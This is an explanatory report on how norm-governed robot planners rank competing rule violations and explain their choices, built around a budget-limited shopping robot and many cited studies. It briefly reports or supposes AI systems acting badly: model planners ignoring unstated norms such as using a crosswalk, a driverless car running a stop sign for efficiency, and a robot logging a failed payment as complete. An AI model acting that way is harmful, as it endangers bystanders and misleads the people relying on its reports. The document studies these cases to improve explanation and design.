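# Generating explanations of why a robot chose one norm violation over another

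## How a robot comes to choose between violations

Explainable planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how software can explain the plans it produces. One of its harder cases is a robot that cannot follow all of its rules at once. For example, a delivery robot may have to keep off the grass and arrive on time when no route does both. The robot then carries out the plan its software ranks least bad, and someone, often the person who cared about the broken rule, asks why. An accurate answer has to draw on how the software represented the rules and compared the violations.

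### Norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits and preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do expect others to queue. Demands also vary in strength. English terms for prohibition range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary research Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on the order of such terms. These differences matter most when every available action breaks some norm, because breaking a weakly demanded norm is less serious.

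For a planner, the software that searches for a course of action and selects the one it ranks best, a norm is a rule the robot is meant to follow, in a form that lets software tell whether a course of action breaks it. A community need not share the rule, so "bring home the watch" can be a norm alongside "do not steal". The robot is also physically able to break the rule. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017) call norms "inherently violable" in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*. For example, a robot can walk out of a shop with goods it has not paid for, and the norm only makes that count against the plan.

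To avoid the effort of writing norms out, a designer might have a large multimodal model, which reads camera images as well as text, plan the robot's actions and infer the norms itself. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each scene, the planner could reach its goal by either following or violating a norm that the instruction left out, such as using the crosswalk. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose when the prompt stated the rule. Newer models may well do better without being told the rule, but explicit norms also help explain the robot's choice, because an explanation can cite exactly which rule the robot broke and which it kept.

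The conflicts at issue here arise when norms are consistent with one another but circumstances, such as too little money or fuel, prevent anyone from satisfying them all. Gasparini and colleagues call these functional conflicts. Norms can also contradict one another. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms (2026)* deals with statements about norms that arrive over time, where one may make obligatory what another makes optional, and uses a logic to determine which statement holds before a plan goes ahead.

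### A model of the world

A planner needs a model of what actions do, often a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a plan produces. Textbook MDPs also attach a numerical reward to each step for the planner to maximise. In the systems described here, norms replace this reward.

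In a stochastic MDP, unlike a deterministic one, an action may lead to any of several next states. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses a stochastic MDP for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. At each time step the person changes rooms with probability 0.125, and they get hurt if there is broken glass on the floor of the room they enter. Leaving the glass there may or may not cause an injury, so the planner has to work with expected costs, which are averages weighted by probability.

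*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a later planner that also works in both kinds of world, although the algorithm for answering why-questions needs a deterministic one. The main example is a small deterministic shop called ShopWorld, where the robot can pick an object up, put it down, buy it or leave the store. Each state records a few facts, including whether the robot is holding the object, whether it has bought it and whether it has left.

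### Norms as formulas about time

A norm against stealing and an instruction to fetch something both concern a whole trajectory. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such statements. It adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The two most important here are "always" (□), which requires something to hold now and at every later step, and "eventually" (◇), which requires it to hold now or at some later step. LTL also has operators for "next" and "until".

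Roboticists still use temporal logic. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator small enough to run on a robot's own hardware. The translator turns the paper's running example, "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", into an "eventually" formula about the street and an "always not" formula about the parking lot, joined by "and".

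ShopWorld has the same pair. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the prohibition on shoplifting is

□ ¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

At no step may it be true that the robot has left the store, is holding the object and has not bought it. The goal is

◇ (leftStore ∧ holding)

At some step the robot must be outside the store with the object in hand. The goal formula leaves out payment altogether. A robot that walks out with a stolen watch satisfies it completely, and only the prohibition counts against the theft. (Many papers, including this one, write "always" as G and "eventually" as F. The symbols □ and ◇ avoid confusion with a norm named G below.)

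The two formulas differ in when the verdict becomes final. A single theft violates the prohibition permanently. *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, by Kupferman and Vardi, gives the standard definitions. A formula is a safety formula if every infinite sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which every continuation violates the formula. It is a co-safety formula if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which every continuation satisfies it. The prohibition is a safety formula, and the goal is a co-safety formula. The 2020 paper appears to swap the two definitions, though its examples use the terms in the standard way. When a shopping trip ends, a prohibition the robot has not breached counts as satisfied, and a goal it has not reached counts as violated.

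Whether a robot has violated a norm can depend on the past, but an MDP state describes only the present. The planner therefore tracks each norm with a small automaton, which has a few internal states (for theft, "none so far" and "has happened") and updates at every step. It then plans over combined states, each made up of a world state and the current state of every automaton. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of norms, so both planners scale badly.

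### Priorities, weights and violation cost

If some plan satisfies every norm, the planner can select it. Otherwise, it needs to measure how bad each plan is. This measure is the violation cost, a total that the planner minimises.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot chooses using only a weight for each norm. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1, not interrupting a conversation 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and protecting people from injury 40,000. Each time step in which the robot suspends a norm adds that norm's weight to the total penalty, with a small discount for later steps. In the broken-glass scenario, ignoring the glass for a single step has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums. In a variant, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. The likely interruption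 adds 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100 after discounting. The total is 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot warns the person and leaves the glass.

Weights allow any violation to be traded against some number of others. Gasparini and colleagues object that a single scale invites "additive fallacies", in which enough minor violations equal a grave one. Legal systems avoid this by sorting offences into levels, such as misdemeanours and felonies. Security classifications are similar, in that leaking one document from a higher level is worse than leaking any number from a lower level. Weights are also hard to set. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that suitable values vary a great deal between driving scenarios and that people easily misread them.

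The 2020 planner adds priorities to norms. No number of lower-priority violations outweighs a single higher-priority one. Weights still apply, but only among norms with the same priority. If the robot can keep either one norm or two others of the same priority, it keeps the one only when its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two.

Put formally, let nᵢ(τ) be the number of times a trajectory τ breaks norm i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that norm. The cost of τ at priority k is

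Cₖ(τ) = Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(τ), summed over the norms with priority k.

The planner first compares two trajectories' costs at the highest priority. If the costs differ, it prefers the trajectory with the lower cost and stops. If they are equal, it moves down one priority and compares again. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. In a stochastic world, the planner follows the same procedure with expected costs.

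Halder and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot get past a broken-down vehicle without crossing the lane boundaries. Of five candidate trajectories, the one that causes a collision ranks last, because collision avoidance has the highest priority. The trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane ranks first, ahead of one that makes more progress but never returns.

Kasenberg and colleagues point out that a designer could imitate priorities with weights alone by giving the top norm a weight greater than the sum of all the weights below it. The designer would then need to know how many norms are below it, which is a problem when each object has its own norm and the number of objects is unknown. Priorities are simpler to state, and they clearly separate moral prohibitions from errands. But no number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a higher-priority one, so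 a robot whose top norm forbids theft will fail a hundred errands rather than steal a paper clip.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one violation, which differs between planners. The vacuum robot's penalty grows with time, so a brief violation is better than a long one. The 2020 planner checks only whether each formula is violated. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, count objects, so the penalty for stealing two things is twice that for stealing one. Halder and colleagues measure the degree of violation, including how far a car strays and for how long. These differences can change what a robot does. If a single yes-or-no norm covers theft of anything in the shop, a robot already leaving with a stolen watch incurs no further penalty under that norm by stealing the glasses too.

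### The shopping example

The example used throughout the rest of this report adapts a two-item version of ShopWorld. An owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, and sends a robot to a shop that sells them. The robot can afford either item but not both. The original has no prices, but in this version the robot has 80 euros, the glasses cost 60 and the watch costs 50. The robot has three norms.

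- **T** (priority 1): never leave the store with anything unpaid. Each stolen object counts as one violation.
- **G** (priority 0, weight 1): leave the store with the glasses.
- **W** (priority 0, weight 1): leave the store with the watch.

T also has weight 1, but its weight doesn't matter while nothing else shares its priority. The original has a single goal, to leave with as many of the objects as possible. Splitting that goal into G and W doesn't change the arithmetic and makes it easier to say which part failed.

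Both items together cost 110 euros, 30 more than the robot has. These are the main plans open to it, best first:

| Plan | Breaks | Cost at priority 1 | Cost at priority 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | W | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | G | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | G and W | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch, take the glasses unpaid | T once | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the glasses, take the watch unpaid | T once | 1 | 0 |
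| Take both unpaid | T twice | 2 | 0 |

The robot buys the glasses and leaves, which breaks W. This result depends on T's priority. If T shared priority 0 with the other two norms and kept its weight of 1, buying the watch and pocketing the glasses would have a total violation weight of 1, the same as the honest purchase.

The top two rows are tied. The watch is 10 euros cheaper, but no norm concerns money, so the saving does not break the tie. Adding a preference for shorter plans would not break it either, because both plans take three actions (pick up, buy, leave). The robot chooses the glasses because of something outside the norms, perhaps the order in which the program lists the actions.

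Back home, the owner looks at the glasses and asks, "Why?" The question could mean several things. The owner may have assumed that 80 euros would cover both items and want to know why the robot broke any norm at all. Or the owner may accept that the robot had to break a norm, but see that it could have brought both items home by stealing one, and want to know why it broke W and not T.

An owner who needed the watch more than the glasses is probably asking why the robot broke W and not G. The two violations carry equal penalties, so a reply that called the glasses more important would sound reasonable but be unfaithful, because it would not match the computation behind the choice. An owner who has heard that theft ranks highest can still ask why it does. Somebody chose the number that gives theft that rank in the planner, and searching over shopping trips will not reveal the reason for it.

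## Identifying the question and the alternative the user has in mind

To answer the owner's "Why?", a robot's software must first turn it into a question it can compute an answer to. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal question as a type plus its arguments. In its example of a parent planning an afternoon, "Do I have the time to buy shoes" has the type "can this goal be satisfied?" and the argument "shopping". A why-question also needs a foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind (B in "why A rather than B?"), which people often leave unstated.

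### Kinds of question

An early list of what a planner should be able to answer comes from Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else?
3. Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than another?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
6. Why do I not need to replan now?

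The questions about replanning come up while a plan is under way, but the other four can all follow a norm violation. Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" about a long plan may only want to know which later step the action makes possible. When the plan is short, Fox and colleagues think it far more likely that the questioner means "I would have done B". Question 3 depends on how the questioner measures plans. For example, an owner who asks why the robot didn't save money by buying the watch is comparing plans by price, which the planner ignored.

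All six questions take the planner's priorities as given. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a ladder of questions, from why an agent chose an action up to why it put one desire ahead of another. "Why does theft rank highest?" belongs near the top.

People also ask robots many questions other than "why". *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who were shown videos and written reports of household robots at work. The largest category, at 21.4%, was questions about the details of what the robot had done. Why-questions made up 9.8%, and only 28% of those stated a foil. Why-questions were far more common in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), where 157 of the 168 questions that 15 participants asked about plans began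 with "why".

The settings probably account for much of the difference. Krarup's participants already knew what the planner could do, so they were left to ask about its choices. An owner who stayed at home is more like the people who read reports in Wachowiak's study, and 36% of the questions about those reports concerned details of execution. However, Wachowiak and colleagues list violations of social norms as future work, so their figures may understate how often people ask "why" after one.

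For the shopping robot, which bought the glasses but not the watch, four kinds of question call for different first steps:

| The owner asks | Kind of question | First step |
|---|---|---|
| "Which rules did you break?" | Factual | Look up the violations (W) |
| "Why did you buy the glasses rather than the watch?" | Why, with a stated foil | Compare with a trip that buys the watch |
| "Why did you buy the glasses?" | Why, with an unstated foil | Find out what the owner expected instead |
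| "Why did you buy the cheaper one?" | Why, with a false premise | Point out that the glasses cost more |

Factual questions are the easiest to answer because they don't require considering other plans. The 2019 system by Kasenberg and colleagues answers three of them: what norms the robot follows, what it did and which norms it broke. A list of norms and a record of the trip are enough to answer these.

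### Checking the premise

The same system represents a why-question as "why φ?", where φ is a temporal-logic statement about the robot's trajectory. It first checks whether φ is true. For example, if the owner asks why the robot didn't buy anything when it did, the system replies that the robot bought the glasses. If φ is true, the system checks whether it could have been false. If so, it finds a trajectory on which φ is false and compares it with the actual one.

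Kasenberg and colleagues assume that a parser has already turned the owner's English into logic. Fouilhé and colleagues gave a similar job to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify the type of question and the goals it concerned. They reviewed 100 of its translations by hand and found 91 correct. Most of the errors were needless requests for clarification or attempts to answer without consulting the software that computes explanations. The model chose from a fixed list of goals, and the system had suggested most of the questions that people asked, so accuracy may be lower when people ask questions in their own words. A newer model would probably do better.

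Letting a language model judge the premise from memory would be riskier. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on questions built around some 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. The failure rate rose to 37–70% when the wording was most insistent, demanding a text with evidence for the claim. A robot can avoid much of this problem because it has a record of its own trip. The language model can translate "the cheaper one" into a claim about prices, and ordinary code can compare the recorded prices.

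Some false premises concern the planner rather than the trip. "Why do the glasses matter more to you?" presupposes a ranking that doesn't exist, since both items have weight 1. Checking the premise against the trajectory, as the 2019 system does, would miss this, so the software also has to compare the premise with the stored weights and priorities.

### How a foil shortens the answer

Once the software has identified the foil, it can leave out everything that doesn't bear on the choice between the two actions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for doing this. A BDI agent is a program that stores beliefs (facts about the world), desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Its designer lays out its options as a tree, in which each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. At some branchings the agent carries out every branch, and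 at others it picks one. An option may have a condition that must hold before the agent can pick it.

A full explanation of an action includes three kinds of factors from the tree: the goals the action serves, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out other options, and the preferences that decided between the remaining options.

Winikoff's example is an agent with the goal of getting coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, provided Ann is in. A shop sells good coffee. On this occasion Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six factors:

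- The goal was kitchen coffee.
- The agent had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- The agent prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Now suppose the question is "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" Either card leads to kitchen coffee, so the goal, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop apply equally to both choices. Comparing the choice with the foil therefore eliminates these four factors and leaves two, which are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that one.

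The filter drops goals and conditions that lie above both actions in the tree, along with any choice made before their branches split. It also drops the conditions that made earlier actions possible. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about this action was presumably not surprised by the ones before it.

To measure how much the filter shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes each and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanations exceeded about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, so the filter works well for larger programs. Because the test only counted factors, it cannot show whether the remaining ones were those a user would need.

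The same filter can work on norms, by dropping any norm that both plans keep or both plans break. For the shopping robot, which kept T and G and broke W, it gives a different answer for each foil:

| Foil | What drops out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the watch | T, which both plans keep | The robot broke W instead of G, at equal cost |
| Buy the watch, take the glasses unpaid | G, which both plans keep | The robot broke W instead of T, which has higher priority |
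| Leave with nothing | T, which both keep, and W, which both break | Buying the glasses satisfied G |

### When the user leaves the foil out

A reporter supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "Because that's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the reporter was asking why he robbed anything at all. Software that explains a robot's choices can also misidentify the alternative the user has in mind.

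One cautious approach is to cover every foil the user might have in mind. Winikoff considers a foil valid if the agent did not do it but could have done it instead of the actual action. Checking this exactly would require searching possible courses of action, so he uses a shortcut based on the tree. The actual action and the foil must fall under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. If the agent took its own card, valid foils include taking a colleague's card and walking to the shop, but not paying at the shop, because the agent would have to walk there first.

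If the user states no foil, the algorithm computes the explanation for each valid foil and takes the union, keeping every factor that matters for at least one of them. In the coffee example, the union contains all six factors because the routes to the shop and the kitchen split at the top of the tree, so nothing can be filtered out when the foil is walking to the shop. The union can be as long as the full explanation, and the savings in the 1,000-tree test, which used one foil at a time, do not apply to it.

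Another approach is to set a default alternative. In Krarup's study, 75 of the 168 questions asked why a plan included some action rather than leaving it out, making this the most common type. Krarup and colleagues turn such a question into a constraint that forbids the action, then have the planner find a new plan. If the owner asks why the robot bought the glasses, the planner looks for the best plan without that purchase, which is to buy the watch. The planner has in effect picked the foil, so an owner who wondered why the robot didn't just keep the money will hear about the watch instead.

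Software can also try to guess the alternative a user has in mind as a person would. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people 15 short scenarios. One group read a why-question about each scenario and chose which of three alternatives the questioner meant. Other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the first group's choices (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what would happen next. Learning the outcome seems to change which alternatives come to mind.

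Language models were less consistent on the same task. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two smaller models agreed in 6 and 5, about as many as random guessing would match. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they may do better if they could reason before answering.

Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, guess the alternative from the user's history instead. When a home automation system does something puzzling, their software scores the system's other rules on four points: how far their conditions overlap with those of the rule that fired, whether the user wrote them, how often they fire and how often the system has explained them before. The action of the top-scoring rule becomes the foil. In the shop, a similar method might infer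 that the owner expected the watch because the owner added W. Herbold and colleagues tried their method in four test scenarios, which show that it runs but give little evidence of how often its guesses are right.

### When the guess is wrong

If the system guesses the wrong foil, the filter may remove the fact the user was missing. In one of Winikoff's test cases, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation includes two facts, that the first side is ready and that the robot has a spatula. The contrastive explanation includes only the spatula, because the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it. This doesn't help someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then and not later. Winikoff suggests this mismatch as a reason why participants in his study preferred the full explanation in this case. Taking the union over valid foils would not necessarily fix the problem,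 because waiting is not a valid foil if the tree has no option of waiting.

The simplest remedy is to ask the user for the foil, as both Winikoff and Besch and Gerstenberg recommend, but an open "rather than what?" may be hard to answer. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to put questions into words. The researchers then added buttons with one to three suggested questions. In the main study, users of the language-model version asked 1,679 questions, 61.7% of which were suggested ones. The shopping robot could offer "rather than the watch?", "rather than both?" and "rather than nothing?"

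Suggested questions also influence what people ask. The system often suggested asking whether any more goals could fit into the plan, which helped make that type of question by far the most common. If a designer leaves "why does theft rank highest?" out of the suggestions, few owners may ask it.

If the software guesses the foil, its answer should name it. "I used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake because I had one" still leaves out that the first side was ready, but the listener can see that it answers a different question and ask again.

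When there are only a few plausible foils, the robot can address all of them instead of guessing which one the user has in mind. The shopping robot might tell its owner, "I could afford only one item. Buying the watch would have been just as good, and bringing home both would have meant stealing one." With twenty norms and hundreds of possible plans, such an answer would be too long, and it would be better to ask the user a short question.

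## Deciding whether to give a cause or a justification

Even a short answer such as "I could afford only one item, and bringing home both would have meant stealing one" mixes a causal explanation of what produced the robot's behaviour with a normative justification of why that behaviour was acceptable or the best available. The remark about money is part of the explanation, and the remark about stealing is part of the justification. Stated more fully, the cause might be "My budget reading was 80, so the planner dropped the watch", and the justification "Stealing is worse than coming home without the watch".

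A cause alone can be a poor answer when someone asks why a robot violated a norm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a driverless car that runs a stop sign. When the horrified passenger asks why, the car replies that it optimises for efficiency. This may describe the software accurately, but it gives the passenger no reason to think that running the sign was acceptable.

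### How causes and justifications come apart

In the shopping example as it stands, both statements are true and both bear on the choice. Small changes to the story separate them.

Suppose the owner had loaded 120 euros onto the robot's payment card, but a faulty reader reported 80. The planner receives the same number as before, so the robot still comes home with only the glasses, and the budget reading still accurately explains why. Stealing is still worse than coming home without the watch, but this no longer justifies coming home without it, because the robot could have paid the 110 euros for both items. The fault is at most an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the outcome was wrong and argues for less blame, whereas a justification is an argument that the choice was right.

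Now suppose the reader works and the card holds 80 euros, but the shop keeps both items in locked cases that open only on payment. The robot cannot steal anything, so it would make the same purchase even without T, the norm against theft. "Stealing is worse than coming home without the watch" is a sound moral reason, and a robot that gave it would seem principled, but the reason played no part in the choice.

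A reason can fit a choice perfectly without having produced it. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) illustrates this with a flagpole, an old example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow did not cause that height. Similarly, an observer who believed that the robot avoided theft on principle would have correctly predicted its purchase, whether or not there were locks.

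Some choices have a cause but no reason in their favour, such as the robot's choice between the equally ranked glasses and watch. A justification can show that buying the glasses was acceptable, but not that they were the better purchase. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a justification must also show why another decision would not have been possible. This standard seems too strict for ties, since the robot could have bought the watch and so could not meet it.

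### Justified agency

Langley (2019) argues in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* that robots should be able to justify themselves as people do. His example is a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The man speeds, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so getting to the hospital quickly took priority over traffic laws and politeness. This explanation is almost entirely about norms, including the ones he broke.

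Langley combines two simpler abilities into what he calls justified agency. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. A system with justified agency follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. A plausible story made up afterwards does not count, so the system has to record, while planning, which options it considered and why it preferred one. To answer a question later, it must find the relevant part of the record and report only what the answer needs.

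Langley hypothesizes that any system with explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, with no extra mechanisms. He reasons that software can represent norms much as it represents goals, so whatever explains the pursuit of goals should also explain compliance with norms. He treats this as an empirical claim. To test it, researchers would add each ability to an existing system separately, then combine them and see whether the system gives acceptable justifications.

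Kasenberg and colleagues' planner gives the hypothesis some support, because it represents the prohibition on theft and the errand in the same temporal logic, so the same procedure can answer questions about either. But a justification may need information that this planner lacks. Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine that refuses a command on normative grounds to cite both the norm and the reasons for it. The shopping planner stores T as a formula with a priority of 1 and doesn't represent how theft affects a shopkeeper, so a designer would have to add that. Langley allows that norms may require richer explanations than goals do.

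### Explanation as selecting causes

Another view is that explaining something means selecting some of its causes. Tim Miller defended a version of this view in a widely cited 2019 review of the social sciences. As Arnold and colleagues summarise it, people who ask why expect an account of selected causes, fitted to what they need to understand. Statistics seldom make a good explanation.

This view can account for the robot's moral reason without a separate category of justification. T's priority helped cause the choice by putting every plan involving theft at the bottom of the ranking, so an explainer can select it like any other cause.

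The approach works only if nobody disputes the priorities. Suppose a thief reprograms the robot so that both errands rank above T. The robot now buys one item, steals the other and explains, accurately, "Bringing home both items ranks above not stealing in my settings." This is as good a causal explanation as the original robot's, but it doesn't show that the ranking is acceptable. The reprogrammed robot also doesn't meet Langley's definition, because it does not follow the norms of its society.

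So a good justification must satisfy both views by citing something that really influenced the choice and appealing to a norm that the listener has reason to accept. Arnold and colleagues similarly want a robot's explanations to cover causes, purposes and norms, and to match how the system actually works on all three.

Lloyd and Lewis, in *Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning*, show one way for software to connect causes with norms. They consider an agent that has been punished and asks why. It may have broken a norm, or the punisher may have misread the situation, acted out of bias or retaliated for strategic reasons. In the last three cases, the punishment has a cause but no justification. Their program reasons backwards from an event to its possible causes. Before it can assume that an event occurred, it has to establish the conditions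 the event depends on. For a punishment, these include the expectations behind the norm. This reasoning produces only plausible hypotheses. A robot that explains its own choice is in a better position, because it can consult a record of its planning.

### What engineers, owners and injured people need

An engineer looking for a fault mainly needs causes. If the card reader is broken, a justification about theft will only hide the problem. The engineer needs the reading, the plans the planner compared and the priorities it applied. Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot may drop an object because its grip failed or because it wrongly believed that someone had told it to. The two drops can look alike, and the engineer can tell them apart only with a record of what the robot was trying to do. Norms appear in such a record too, but the engineer treats them as settings to check, for example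 by confirming that T had priority 1.

An owner usually needs both. The justification helps the owner decide whether to trust the robot with another errand, and the cause indicates what to change, which here means sending 30 euros more. The foil often determines which should come first. The robot should start with the justification if the owner asks "Why didn't you just take the watch?", but with the cause if the owner asks "Why the glasses rather than the watch?", because its choice between those two items didn't depend on a norm.

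Unlike owners, injured third parties never agreed to the robot's priorities. Langley mentions a self-driving car that swerves into another car because it has no other way to avoid a jaywalker. The people in the other car can reasonably demand a justification, and a description of the self-driving car's sensors would not provide one. But they also need to know the cause. If a fault made the self-driving car detect the jaywalker late, swerving may have been the best option left, but someone may still be to blame for leaving the car with so few options.

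Sometimes no justification exists. Suppose the robot's payment for the glasses fails, the robot records it as complete, and the shopkeeper later asks why it left without paying. "My highest-priority norm is never to steal" would be true but useless. The shopkeeper needs the robot to admit that it didn't pay, explain why, and hand over the 60 euros. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence as ways for a robot to repair trust after moral and performance violations and, as its title indicates, recommends compensation. Giving a cause or a justification may be a poor substitute for paying the shopkeeper.

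Bystanders may need an answer while they can still act on it. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a distressed bystander pushed its buttons to reach the police, but the buttons did not call them and the robot continued on its way. Arnold and colleagues suggest that such a robot could state its role, the rules it follows and the fact that only a city official can redirect it. With that information, the bystander would have known to look for help elsewhere, which was the urgent need. The explanation would not have justified giving the robot buttons that seemed to summon help, and its designers would have to answer for that.

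### What people want to hear when a robot refuses

Several experiments have tested which kind of reason people prefer, but many involve robots that refuse commands. A refusal comes before any violation, and the listener is often the person who proposed the wrongdoing. An owner who asks about a missing watch has usually done nothing wrong, so findings about refusals may not apply to that case.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied commands that were both wrong and difficult for the robot. They showed 97 American participants videos in which a small humanoid robot stood between two people, one of them asleep. The other told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations of action and contents. For each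 command, they watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred. One refusal gave no reason, one said the act would be wrong, one gave the robot's chance of failing (10, 50 or 100%), and one gave both reasons.

| Reason given in the refusal | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot might fail | 13 | 4% |
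| None | 20 | 7% |

Participants wanted the moral reason in 89% of the 291 choices and split almost evenly over whether to add the practical one. Preferences barely changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. Hanson and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence that neither factor mattered, but their test appears to treat each person's three choices as independent, which would overstate the strength of that evidence.

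The participants' comments help explain the split. One objected that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Another thought it useful to know that the robot throws badly, because a user might someday ask it to throw something away. The experiment probably understated the value of practical information, because participants had read about the robot's abilities before watching the videos. An owner who doesn't know the robot's budget would learn more from such information.

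Hanson and colleagues also describe how each reason can mislead on its own. A robot that cites only a norm may imply that it could have carried out the command, while one that cites only its inability may imply that it was willing. The shopping robot faces a similar problem when it explains its choice afterward. If it says only "I couldn't afford the watch," its owner can't tell whether it would have stolen the watch given the chance. The owner also wouldn't learn from "Stealing is wrong" that 30 more euros would have solved the problem. The robot can avoid both misunderstandings by giving both reasons in one sentence.

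The tone of a refusal matters as well. Hanson and colleagues cite Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), who found that a robot became less likeable when its politeness did not match the severity of the violation. Mott and others later proposed "bounded proportionality", in which robots match their responses to the severity of a violation but use only some of the politeness strategies that people use. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reassesses that idea with quantitative and qualitative methods. These studies concern how a robot should respond to someone else's norm violation. When the violation is the robot's own, proportion may matter more for how much it says. An injury needs a longer explanation than a missing watch, for which one sentence is enough.

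### What people accept after something has gone wrong

Malle and Phillips (2023) studied a situation closer to the shopping robot's. According to Hanson and colleagues, the robots in that study faced moral dilemmas, where acting and not acting may both violate norms. Justifications based on normative principles preserved trust and reduced blame, while correct causal explanations that cited no norm did not. This suggests that a robot forced to break a norm should say which norm it was protecting, not just describe how it reached its decision.

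A justification does not always fully repair trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a human or robot partner explained itself after its team ran into a hazard. The partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired trust on every dimension measured. Citing a choice restored belief in the partner's ability, but not in its benevolence or integrity. Human and robot partners repaired trust equally well.

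These results are compatible if the quality of the reason matters. In the dilemmas, some norm was at risk whatever the robot did, and the robot appealed to a moral principle. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, the partner had knowingly put speed ahead of the team's safety, a priority many people would reject. If an explanation reveals a priority the listener rejects, the listener has good reason to trust the robot less.

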